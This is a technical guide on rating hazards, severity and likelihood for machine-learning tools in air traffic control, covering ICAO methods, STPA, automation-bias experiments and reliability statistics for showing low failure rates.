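For the conflict tool, the external interfaces include the model's supplier, the radar data provider, neighbouring air traffic services and the airlines that file flight plans. Internally, the engineers who maintain the data feed must tell the controllers' managers when they change it, and the training department must know what the tool cannot do. The amendment does not list such interfaces or specify what a supplier must disclose. Since a firm that only trains and sells models has no duty of its own under Annex 19, the service must get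 the information through its contract. At a minimum, it needs to know the operational design domain, where the training data came from, what the tool does outside its domain, and how much notice it will get before an update.

ICAO advises organisations to look for interface hazards together where they can, and gives the example of an aircraft turnaround, where several companies work around the same aircraft at once. A joint session makes sense for a bought-in model because the supplier knows where the model is weak and the service knows which of those weaknesses its traffic will expose. A small service may have trouble persuading a large supplier to take part. ICAO's *STPA* (2024) suggests that organisations whose key processes are largely run by contractors pool resources with others for the analysis, and several buyers of the same model could do that.

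IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reported that more detailed guidance for Amendment 2 was late because the amendment's final review had been postponed and resources were short. It also reported that the working group on risk management had discussed using AI to help analyse safety information, which is a different subject from the hazards of AI itself.

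### Finding hazards by function

A catalogue like the one above is a useful prompt, but a team also needs a method for working through its own system in order. In functional hazard assessment, which manufacturers use at the start of certification, the team first lists the system's functions. It then asks what would happen if each function were absent, late, wrong or active when not wanted, and whether anyone would notice. For each answer, the team describes the effect on the crew, the controllers and the aircraft, and only then classifies the severity and sets requirements.

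For the function "suggest a resolution", the first pass might look like this.

| What goes wrong | Would the controller notice? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | Yes, if expecting one | The controller solves the conflict unaided, with more work |
| A late suggestion | Probably | Less time and fewer options |
| A wrong suggestion that looks wrong | Yes | Distraction |
| A wrong suggestion that looks right | Perhaps not | The controller may issue it, and the aircraft come too close |

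The team can fill in this table without knowing how the model works internally, which is an advantage with machine learning, but the table doesn't show which traffic will produce the last row. The analysis also takes functions largely one at a time, so it is weaker at finding problems that arise from interactions between functions that each work properly.

### Bow-tie diagrams

To draw a bow-tie diagram, the subject of ICAO's *Bowtie* (2022), the team puts the unwanted event, called the top event, in the middle. The threats that could cause it go on the left, and its harmful consequences go on the right. The team then adds preventive controls on the left and controls that limit the damage on the right. Finally, it notes the escalation factors, which are the reasons a control might not work.

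In the conflict case, the hazard would be the converging traffic, and the top event would be an instruction that fails to keep two aircraft apart. A plausible but wrong suggestion is one threat. The controls on the left are the controller's own check and perhaps a conventional program that recalculates both flight paths. The controls on the right are the ground system's short-term conflict alert and the cockpit collision-avoidance equipment. A busy sector is an escalation factor for the controller's check. The conventional program has one too, because it uses the same radar feed as the model and a faulty track could cause errors in both.

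SafeTeam, a European research consortium on digital assistants in aviation, questions the bow-tie method in *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025). In September 2024 the UK Civil Aviation Authority hosted 21 consortium members at Gatwick for a two-day workshop. They found that bow-tie diagrams show simple chains of cause and effect well but are poorly suited to learning systems and to how people and machines interact. They concluded that the method is not appropriate for higher levels of automation.

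That conclusion probably goes too far for the conflict tool. It came from discussion and exercises rather than from a comparison of methods on a working system, and SafeTeam acknowledges that its own three uses were not mature enough to show which method is best. The tool's model is also static, so it does not learn in service, and a controller still makes the decision. The point about people and machines still applies. The diagram shows the controller's check as a separate barrier, but months of good suggestions from the tool may weaken that check.

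### STPA: unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents can happen when every part works. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the accident model behind it in 2004 and published the method in a book in 2011. ICAO describes the analysis in four steps, shown here for the conflict tool.

1. The team decides which losses it wants to prevent and which states of the whole system could lead to them. The loss here is a collision, and the dangerous state is two aircraft closer together than the minimum.
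2. It draws the control structure. Commands run downwards, from the supervisor to the controller and from the controller to the pilots. Feedback runs upwards, as radar tracks and radio replies. The tool's suggestions are one of the controller's sources of information.
3. It takes each command and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe: someone gives it when it is dangerous, fails to give it when it is needed, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lets it last too long or end too soon. A turn that the controller forgets to cancel is an example of the last.
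4. It works out why each unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might not be carried out properly.

In one case that Step 4 can uncover, the tool suggests a climb that is safe at that moment, but the controller is on the telephone to the next sector and issues the instruction 40 seconds later, when another aircraft has come within range. The model was right, the display worked and the controller followed the advice, so a list of wrong outputs would not have led the team to this case. A fairly simple remedy is to make the suggestion disappear when it is no longer safe.

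STPA uses the word "hazard" differently from Annex 19. An STPA hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as two aircraft being too close together. An ICAO register would usually list that state as a consequence. A team that copies STPA hazards into the hazard column is therefore entering consequences as hazards, and will go on to rate only the collision. STPA also gives no precise procedure for quantifying risk, so the team must still rate likelihood and severity as a separate step.

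ICAO's *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026) explains when the extra work is worthwhile. It distinguishes complicated systems, such as a jet engine, which experts can predict by following causes and effects, from complex ones, such as an airline's maintenance facility, which they cannot always predict from the separate parts. A static model on its own is closer to a complicated system, but a control room that uses one is complex. Psych Safety's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies* reports that ICAO scored seven methods against seven principles of systems thinking. The risk matrix failed five, and only STPA and one other method, which studies how normal variations in work combine, met them all. The matrix's low score is a weaker criticism than it seems, because the other two methods were built on systems thinking and the matrix was meant for rating risks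 rather than finding them.

### Too many results: the air-taxi study

A thorough STPA can produce more unsafe commands than a team can deal with. El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, found 318 in the planned operation of electric air taxis and developed a way to rank them. In one, an air taxi is approaching the landing pad with little battery left, and the aerodrome tells it to hold for too long. The order to hold and the low battery are both normal, but together they could bring the aircraft down.

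The ranking of unsafe commands combines two scores. The analysts calculate one from the severity of the worst loss and the influence of whoever gives the command. Experts supply the other by judging how critical, controllable and detectable the unsafe command is. The analysts then run a simulation that varies the experts' scores at random to test how much the ranking depends on them. They classed 110 commands, about a third of the total, as high priority.

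The severity score comes from a list of 20 possible losses, which the UK regulator, an air traffic service, an aircraft company and a landing-site company ranked together. Death of everyone involved scores 20, a complete loss of customer confidence scores 16, and minor injuries score 10. That order may suit a company planning its development work, but ICAO's severity scale measures harm and loss of safety margin, so an airline or air traffic service could not simply convert the scores into ICAO's severity letters. The scores also don't include how often an unsafe command will occur. The ranking helps a team decide what to examine first, but the team still has to do the ICAO rating. The random variation shows whether disagreement among the experts matters, but it cannot reveal an error they all share.

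### Can the list ever be complete?

For conventional equipment, a team can go through the parts and ask how each might fail, but a learned component has no such list of parts. If the conflict tool handles 20 aircraft and each can be at any of 20 flight levels, there are about 10²⁶ arrangements, even before counting differences in position, speed or direction. The model may be wrong in some of them, and nobody can say which. On this view, any hazard list for the tool will be incomplete, and a register that looks complete will be falsely reassuring.

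The register lists hazards rather than inputs, and a tool that can only suggest instructions can go wrong in only a few ways. The four rows of the functional assessment nearly cover them, but only because the descriptions are broad. "A wrong suggestion that looks right" covers every arrangement of inputs that could produce one, but does not help anyone recognise the dangerous arrangements. Uncertainty about those arrangements therefore affects the likelihood rating instead of the list of hazards.

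Stating the domain recovers some of the detail. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work this takes. The study, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), covers a form of ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. The system looks up its advice in a precalculated table that is hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. Neural networks can compress the table, but on their own they lose some of it, so the compressed version may give different advice from the original.

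Werner and colleagues start with the people who will use the system and the situations they will meet, including some outside the intended conditions. They then describe the operating conditions of the whole system, divide its functions among its parts, and derive a separate domain for the part that contains the networks. This domain is more detailed than the earlier descriptions because it gives each parameter's distribution as well as its range, which shows where examples will be scarce. Finally, they use it to help choose the networks' inputs. For ACAS X, this method produced a more detailed domain than earlier ones for the same use.

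A hazard team can ask what happens at the edge of each range and look for rare inputs in the thin parts of each distribution. More detail does not prove that the networks are safe, however, and Werner and colleagues say that their framework meets only some of EASA's objectives. A domain also contains only the parameters that someone thought of. If every aircraft in the training data had a working transponder, and nobody listed that as a condition, an aircraft with a broken one will seem to be inside the domain.

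Engineers can also compare the ACAS X networks entry by entry with the original table, which gives the intended advice for every entry. DLR's approach builds on this kind of check with a hybrid design called a Safety Net, which saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. Engineers can't check the conflict tool this way because no table of right answers exists for a controller's traffic.

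Organisations also correct their hazard lists in service, through reports and monitoring. This works for errors that occur harmlessly many times before they hurt anyone, but it helps little with an error that causes an accident the first time it appears.

ICAO requires due diligence in finding significant, foreseeable hazards, not a complete list. That standard is workable for the conflict tool, but it is stricter than it may seem because it covers errors in traffic nobody has described. Engineers know that trained models make errors on unfamiliar inputs, so such errors are foreseeable. The hazard register should include an entry for them alongside the specific hazards, and the team should not close that entry just because it has run out of examples.

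The objection is strongest against the language model that reads notices and answers questions, because its function and domain are both too broad to limit the list of possible errors. The service can limit the list by having the model extract only the closed areas and times from a notice, and having a conventional program check that each area exists. The team then has a short list of errors to consider: a missed area, an added area, or a wrong time.

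## Severity: a property of the use, not of the model

Severity is the harm that one might reasonably expect a hazard to cause. ICAO asks a team to consider physical harms, including death or serious injury to people who are in the aircraft, touch part of it or stand in its jet blast. Structural damage to the aircraft also counts, as does damage to air traffic or airport equipment that affects separation or landings. A trained model can cause these harms only if a person or machine acts on its output, or fails to act because of it, so a team cannot determine the severity letter by examining the model.

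### Expected harm and worst credible harm

Manufacturers use a more pessimistic standard, the worst credible effect, which is the worst that could realistically follow, excluding long chains of unrelated coincidences. For example, most aircraft that lose separation still pass each other safely, so an air traffic service rating the expected harm will call this a serious incident and rate it C. A manufacturer rating the worst credible effect could well arrive at a collision, which is catastrophic.

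The manufacturer has good reason to be pessimistic, because it classifies the failure before anyone has used the equipment and without knowing every operator's traffic. An operator knows its own traffic and can revise a rating later.

The two standards are similar, because ICAO also counts the worst foreseeable situation and, for product design, intends "foreseeable" to have the same meaning as in the airworthiness rules. A team can respect both by giving the conflict tool two lines in the register, one for loss of separation and one for collision. With the earlier invented figures, a loss of separation occurs about once in eight years, which is 3C. If one loss of separation in 10,000 ends in a collision, a collision occurs about once in 80,000 years, which is 1A. Both cells are yellow. Rating only the expected outcome omits the collision, while giving the collision the likelihood of the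 loss of separation incorrectly puts it in 3A, a red cell.

### One model in three uses

Suppose an air traffic service has a model that predicts how close two aircraft will come, and uses the identical version for three jobs.

| Use | What a wrong prediction leads to | Severity to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight analysis of last month's traffic, to find busy crossing points | A misleading chart, which planners compare with other data | E, or D if it causes extra work |
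| Advice to a controller | An instruction that brings two aircraft too close | C |
| Instructions sent straight to the aircraft, with no controller involved | Two aircraft that keep converging, with no controller to intervene | A |

The model is equally good in the first and last rows. Any of the three uses could in principle lead to a collision, even the chart if planners redrew the airspace based on it. The uses differ in how much stands between a wrong prediction and a collision, and therefore in the outcome a team can reasonably expect.

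The aircraft's own collision-avoidance equipment makes a collision less likely but no less severe, so it doesn't justify a milder letter in the last row.

### Does a human in the loop lower severity?

An operator might similarly argue that a wrong suggestion is a nuisance and deserves a D, because the tool only advises and the controller decides. This holds only if the controller notices the error, has time to act on it, and is still practised enough to solve the problem without the tool.

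**Noticing the error.** People tend to rely on automated outputs even when other information contradicts them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested 192 people in a simulated air traffic control task. One aid highlighted aircraft in conflict or nearly so and left the participant to resolve the conflicts. Another resolved them itself. The automation failed once for each participant. Participants were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the failure with the highlighting aid than with the resolving aid.

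This is awkward for the argument, because the highlighting aid is the more purely advisory one. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants over-relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. When only the resolving aid failed, participants with both aids noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had the resolving aid alone, and their miss rate was 8 points lower. When both aids failed, their miss rate was 15 points higher. A second aid therefore seems to help only if it keeps working when the first one fails, which is doubtful if both use the same radar feed.

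People can follow wrong advice even though it should be easier to catch than missing advice, because it gives them something to check. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that recommended the correct turn 87.5 per cent of the time. They knew the aid was imperfect. They followed its advice in 75.3 per cent of trials when it was correct and 56.6 per cent when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent, but not well. Showing the aid's confidence beside its advice brought no benefit.

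People are also less likely to correct an error when correcting it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A controller who rejects a suggested turn has to work out another one, usually while busy.

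Most of these participants were not professionals. Licensed controllers might do better, but experience seems to help only partly. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. These percentages do not apply directly to a control room, because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than anyone would accept there. But rarer errors might well make people less watchful.

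Some evidence also comes from professional pilots using an ordinary autopilot with no machine learning. Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, put 20 of them in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft and let ice build up gradually. On autopilot, eight noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when they flew by hand. The difference in average detection time was about eight seconds and fell just short of statistical significance. With a gradual engine failure, which showed on an instrument, the autopilot made no difference. Six of the eight pilots who noticed the ice late did not have their hands on the control column, which was moving as the autopilot compensated for the ice. Whether a person notices an error seems to depend a good deal on whether it produces a cue they can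 see or feel.

**Having time to act.** In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) define a human as "in the loop" only if there is time to evaluate each recommended action before approving it. They think this arrangement suits decisions that are far apart in time, such as planning a route.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly people respond when automation misses a conflict. In a simulation, 204 student participants completed three half-hour sessions with an aid that missed six of 30 conflicts. People whose aid normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the missed ones than people whose aid only highlighted them. In that time, two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each close 3 nautical miles.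 The delay hardly matters if a tool looks ten minutes ahead, but it takes up a fifth of the available time if the tool looks only one minute ahead.

Unlike Bowden and colleagues, Griffiths and colleagues found no significant difference in how many missed conflicts the two groups caught, possibly because their participants met six failures and had reason to expect more. Failures of a good tool in daily use are more like the single, unexpected one in Bowden's study. Griffiths and colleagues also found that participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. So the check is probably weakest on busy afternoons, when conflicts are most common.

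Controllers treat time as a condition of using an automated assistant. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, used workshops with expert controllers to set limits on what an assistant may take over, when control may pass between it and the controller, and how far ahead the controller should see what is coming.

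When there is no time for a pilot to react, designers sometimes reverse the roles and have software back up the pilot. The F-16 fighter has a conventional program that takes control when the pilot is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and Li counted 13 pilots it had saved since 2014.

Direct evidence is thinnest on whether people stay practised enough. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* cites several FAA alerts and circulars telling airlines to keep pilots practised in manual flying. These show that the regulator takes the problem seriously, but they don't measure how fast the skills fade. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* points to research in which people who use automation cross-check information less often, but that change of habit could occur without any loss of skill.

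Griffiths and colleagues' experiment can't settle the matter either. Their participants had spent an hour judging conflicts by hand and another half-hour practising the full task manually just before they got the aid, so the 12-second delay appeared in people with recent manual practice. A controller who has relied on a tool for two years might be slower still, but nobody can infer that from a 90-minute test.

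### Making harm rarer or making it milder

Even if the controller notices a wrong suggestion, has time to reject it and has kept in practice, the severity stays at C rather than dropping to D, because the controller's check affects the likelihood. In the earlier example, controllers reject 99 per cent of the wrong suggestions and a loss of separation occurs about once in eight years. If they accepted wrong advice as often as Pharmer's students did, there would be about seven losses of separation a year. Trained controllers should do far better than that, but a loss of separation is a serious incident at either rate.

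A person lowers severity by reducing the harm done when the unwanted event happens. Suppose an automatic taxi system steers an airliner towards a stationary one. Pilots who usually brake in time to prevent the collision make such collisions less likely. A pilot who brakes too late to prevent it, but hits at walking pace instead of 20 knots, makes the collision less severe, leaving a dented wingtip but an intact fuel tank.

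A team that lowers both the likelihood and severity ratings because of the same check has counted one safeguard twice. This mistake can change the tolerability result, since 2C is yellow and 2D is green.

### What EASA's levels add

EASA divides each of its three levels of AI in two. Level 1A adds to what a person can perceive or analyse, and Level 1B helps them choose a decision or action. Level 2 covers cooperation (2A) and closer collaboration (2B) between a person and the system. At Level 3A a person safeguards the system, usually from a distance, and at Level 3B nobody supervises it.

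EASA separates this classification from criticality and uses both to decide how much to require of an applicant. The two can differ widely, as these invented examples show.

| | Mild outcome | Severe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot can check on a chart | Highlighting conflicts for a controller who has stopped looking elsewhere |
| Level 3 | A light drone that photographs crops over an empty field | A heavy cargo drone that flies itself over a town |

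A higher level often brings a more severe letter, because each step up removes a chance for someone to intervene. A team should therefore rate severity again whenever a component changes level, but it can't infer the letter from the level alone. In its September 2026 paper, EASA warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked for assurance in proportion to both the risk and the degree of reliance. The level doesn't determine reliance either, since people in Bowden's experiment relied heavily on the aid that did less.

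### One flaw across a fleet

ICAO's severity letters rate one outcome at a time, which is a problem when many aircraft carry the same model. Suppose an airline's 200 aircraft each land four times a day and carry a model that warns crews of an unsafe approach. If the model gives a false warning once in 10,000 landings, the fleet gets one about every 12 days. Each time, the crew breaks off the landing and tries again, which is a nuisance and rates D.

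Now suppose an airport changes its approach lights overnight and the new pattern triggers the warning in every one of the airline's aircraft that arrives the next morning. Twenty abandoned landings are only a nuisance when spread over eight months, but within an hour they could leave the approach controller too overloaded to work accurately and some crews short of fuel, which fits the description of B.

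ICAO's question about other equipment of the same type is part of the likelihood rating. It helps a team estimate how often the false warning will occur, but it doesn't prompt them to consider what happens when many occur at once. The team can rate that case by entering "many simultaneous false warnings at one airport" as a separate consequence, with its own severity letter and likelihood number.

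That remedy has limits. A is the highest severity rating, so a flaw that destroys one aircraft and a flaw that destroys three on the same day get the same letter. An airline's register also covers only its own operation. If ten airlines use the model and each has two abandoned landings that morning, each may correctly record a minor event, even though the twenty landings together rate a B for the airport.

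### A margin that shrinks slowly

Suppose controllers used to leave about 8 nautical miles between crossing aircraft, although the minimum is 5. The conflict tool suggests smaller turns because its developers favoured short detours, and over a year the usual spacing falls to 6. Nobody breaks the minimum or files a report, and each crossing on its own would rate E. But the spare distance has shrunk from about 3 miles to 1, so a late turn that would once have been harmless can now cause a loss of separation.

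ICAO's descriptions of B and C refer to "large" and "significant" reductions in safety margins, but ICAO gives no threshold for either word, and the team can't apply them without knowing what the spacing was before the tool arrived. The thinner margin is also a hazard in ICAO's vocabulary, because it is a condition rather than an outcome. The team can enter it as a hazard and rate the loss of separation that it makes more likely. The severity of that loss is still C, but its likelihood number should rise.

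All this depends on someone measuring the spacing, because staff may not notice the change on their own. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids whose reliability silently fell by 5 or 10 per cent, or not at all. Participants reported small losses less often when the aid had started at 90 per cent reliability than when it had started at 75. The decline of an aid good enough for a control room may therefore be especially hard to see. ICAO suggests that teams look for hazards with monitoring systems that can detect "practical drift", the slow departure of daily work from what its designers intended. An industry specialist quoted by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic services, says such monitoring is still developing for trained models.

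## Likelihood: frequency, history and degree of belief

After a team has decided how much harm a wrong suggestion could do, it needs to rate how likely that harm is on a scale from 1 to 5. An airport can base its rating for runway excursions on how many it has had, but a newly trained model has no operating history, and how often it errs depends on the inputs it receives. The team therefore has to decide what the number means before it looks for evidence.

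### Three meanings in one scale

ICAO's likelihood table mixes three kinds of statement. "Likely to occur many times" is about frequency, "has occurred rarely" is about history, and "almost inconceivable" is about belief, because it describes what the assessor can imagine.

Frequency, history and degree of belief usually lead to the same likelihood level when a risk is familiar. An airline with thirty years of bird-strike records has a history, can calculate a frequency from it, and has good reason to trust the result. The three can lead to different levels when the equipment is new.

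When two tools have the same expected frequency of an outcome, ICAO's likelihood scale can give the worse rating to the one with better evidence. Suppose 20 control centres have used one conflict tool for ten years, and it has contributed to 20 losses of separation, or about one per centre every ten years. A rival tool is new, and its developer, after a meeting, estimates the same rate. The older tool gets a 3 because the outcome "has occurred rarely", while the new one gets a 2 because the outcome is "not known to have occurred".

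A frequency also needs a unit, and ICAO's table has none. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a rate per hour for a system that actively controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure on demand for one that acts only when something else has gone wrong. A terrain warning acts only on demand. If it misses one danger in 100, and the fleet meets a real danger once in ten years, it misses a real danger about once in 1,000 years, regardless of how many hours the fleet flies in between.

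### The no-history trap

"Not known to have occurred" is true of every outcome of a component that has never been in service, so the table, read literally, lets a team rate the likelihood of any such outcome as 2 without evidence. Because no cell in row 2 of ICAO's example matrix is red, a team that relies on the history wording will never find a new component intolerable until it is known to have caused harm. If the outcome is catastrophic, the first accident moves the rating from 2A to 3A, which is red.

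This is an inference from the two tables, and neither the *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* nor ICAO's 2023 guide mentions it. ICAO could fairly answer that the main wording of level 2 is "very unlikely to occur" and the words in brackets only illustrate it, so a team still needs a reason to think the outcome very unlikely. That reading is better, but a team could easily rely on the bracketed words alone. ICAO reports that inspectors already meet users who adjust definitions or data until a risk falls in the green region. One sample scale in the guide goes further than the standard table by pairing "no past history" with a rate of about one in 50 million flights.

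Nancy Leveson makes a similar criticism of the American military's matrix in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*. She objects that historical data describe the past, while people usually build a new system because the old ones no longer serve. She also cites psychological research showing that people judge an event unlikely when they cannot easily think of a way for it to happen. Such judgments are unreliable for a machine-learning model whose errors nobody can list.

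Leveson describes a naval vessel that entered service based on its official risk assessment. Within two months it collided with a submarine, in a sequence of events much like one that an STPA study had found and the project had ignored. This is an anecdote from the inventor of STPA, so it carries limited weight.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares the early records of complex systems with what people expected or later achieved. Rockets failed on 28 per cent of their first five launches, against about 7 per cent over the long run. A study of nuclear reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but three occurred worldwide in about 15,000. For the Space Shuttle, a 1982 estimate based on engineering judgement put the chance of losing a crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000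 per flight. A later analysis, using lessons from both fatal accidents, put it at about 1 in 12 for the first flight.

The Delta rocket was an exception. Its designers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, and Benjamin and colleagues found almost no extra early risk from unknown causes. There is no reason to expect the same multiples for an advisory tool as for rockets, but a missing record is probably still a reason to rate a novel component higher, unless it is a small change to something well tried.

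An organisation can avoid this trap by rewriting level 2 as "not known to have occurred" in a stated amount of use. How much use is enough is a statistical question, and the answer depends on what it means for a static model to have a failure probability.

### Adding up the inputs a model gets wrong

For a static model, chance enters only through the inputs, so Pai adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

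p = Σ wrong(x) × Pr(x)

The sum is over every possible input x. Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation, and wrong(x) is 1 if the model's response to x is incorrect and 0 if it is correct.

Nobody can compute this sum input by input for the conflict tool, but a team can approximate it by grouping the traffic. The invented example below breaks down the 10,000 suggestions the tool makes in a month.

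| Traffic | Suggestions | Share wrong | Wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,499 | 1 in 2,000 | 4.7 |
| Diversions around thunderstorms | 500 | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Emergency descents | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |

The figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on both the model and the traffic. In a stormy month with 2,000 diversions, the same model would make about 25 wrong suggestions. If such weather lasted and controllers still rejected 99 per cent of the errors, the expected frequency of losses of separation would rise from one every eight years to about one every three and a half years, with no change to the software.

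Pai treats a model's failure probability as constant only while the distribution of inputs stays stable, so a likelihood rating should include the period and place for which the team expects that stability. If the mix of inputs changes, which engineers call "distribution shift", the team can recalculate the probability as long as it knows the error rate for each kind of traffic. It cannot do this for traffic for which it has no error rate, such as the first air taxis in the sector.

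Rare cases have the opposite effect because they add little to the total number of errors. The tool gets half of all emergency descents wrong, but these account for only one in 20 of its errors. Those errors may also be the most likely to end in a collision. A team that multiplies the average error rate by the average harm will miss this. The team can instead give emergency descents their own line in the register, with a likelihood based on how often they occur and how often the tool gets them wrong.

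Successive errors also tend to be correlated. Suppose the tool updates its prediction six times before the controller must act, and misses a real conflict in one update out of ten. If the updates were independent, it would miss all six only once in a million conflicts. But each update uses nearly the same radar picture as the one before, so whatever caused the first miss may well last through all six, and the true figure could be close to one in ten. Pai has the same problem with pictures from a taxiing aircraft's camera. He assumes independence when he sets requirements for his sign detector, but says engineers must not assume it when they check whether the detector meets them.

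All these calculations assume that nobody is choosing the inputs, but an attacker who can broadcast false aircraft positions can repeatedly send the one arrangement in a billion that the model gets wrong. The likelihood of harm then depends on whether someone has the means and the motive, which testing on ordinary traffic can't measure. The team should therefore rate deliberate interference on a separate line. ICAO suggests that large organisations include security staff in the assessment team, and they could help with this rating.

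### What a test without failures can show

Suppose the tool goes through N independent trials, drawn from the traffic it will meet, and never fails. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN). This chance falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/N. If p were any higher, the tool would get through N trials without a failure less than one time in 20.

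If each hour of operation counts as a trial, the bound gives how long a test would have to run to support each safety objective used in certification.

| Objective, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (minor) | 3,000 | 11 days |
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 30 million | 300 years |
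| 1 in a billion (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement by more than half, to about 4.7/N.

The same arithmetic applies to "not known to have occurred". To show with 95 per cent confidence that an outcome happens no more than once in ten years, a control centre needs about thirty years without it, or ten similar centres need three years each. The Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. That record could rule out only a risk above roughly 1 in 8 per flight, but according to Benjamin and colleagues, a string of successes had made people overconfident.

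Dependent trials provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a test set contains 6,000 correct predictions from 1,000 conflicts, a developer who counts every prediction will report an upper bound of 1 in 2,000. Counting each conflict once gives about 1 in 330. The second figure is safer because the six predictions for each conflict are almost the same test repeated.

### The case against very small numbers

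In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli made the classic argument that testing cannot measure the lowest failure rates. They considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

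Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then ruled out the obvious ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and predict from the trend how reliable the program has become. When they tried this on data from a real programming experiment, the trend for one program implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

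Another is to have separate teams write three versions and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, two trained networks from different suppliers may both be weak on emergency descents because few such descents exist to learn from.

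Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and a computer can test each one quickly, testing runs much faster than real operation. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their million years shrinks to 16 months. The conflict tool receives inputs more often, making about 14 suggestions an hour, but a computer could still replay a year of them in an afternoon. The limit is the supply of traffic situations, because each trial needs a new, realistic one and a trustworthy judgement of the right answer. Rerunning old recordings adds no new evidence.

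Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result using Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An observer who has no prior view and has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, the observer must practically have believed from the start that the system would run that long without failure.

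That belief could come from a developer's record, but records are short. If all n of a developer's earlier products succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent, far short of the certainty that a target of one in a billion requires. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure resemblance between programs.

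Mathematical proof is a different method, and it has become much more practical since they wrote. It still requires a formal definition of the correct output, which the conflict tool lacks.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to supply a complete prior, a curve that gives a weight to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed, so people tend to pick a curve that makes the mathematics easy, and its shape can make the result more optimistic than they intended.

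Reliability researchers, several of them at Littlewood's centre at City, University of London, responded with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure, before any testing, that the conflict tool fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. The air traffic service needs to be 95 per cent sure of no more than once in 1,000 hours. In the worst case, if the engineer is right, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. If the engineer is wrong, it is just above 1 in 1,000, because a much higher rate would soon show itself in a test. After n hours without failure, the confidence that the tool meets the target is at least

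θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)]

where θ is the prior confidence of 0.9, ε is 1 in 10,000 and p is 1 in 1,000. The result reaches 95 per cent after about 830 hours, compared with 3,000 hours when testing is the only evidence.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 or better | Failure-free hours needed for 95 per cent confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3,270 |
| 70 per cent | 2,330 |
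| 90 per cent | 830 |

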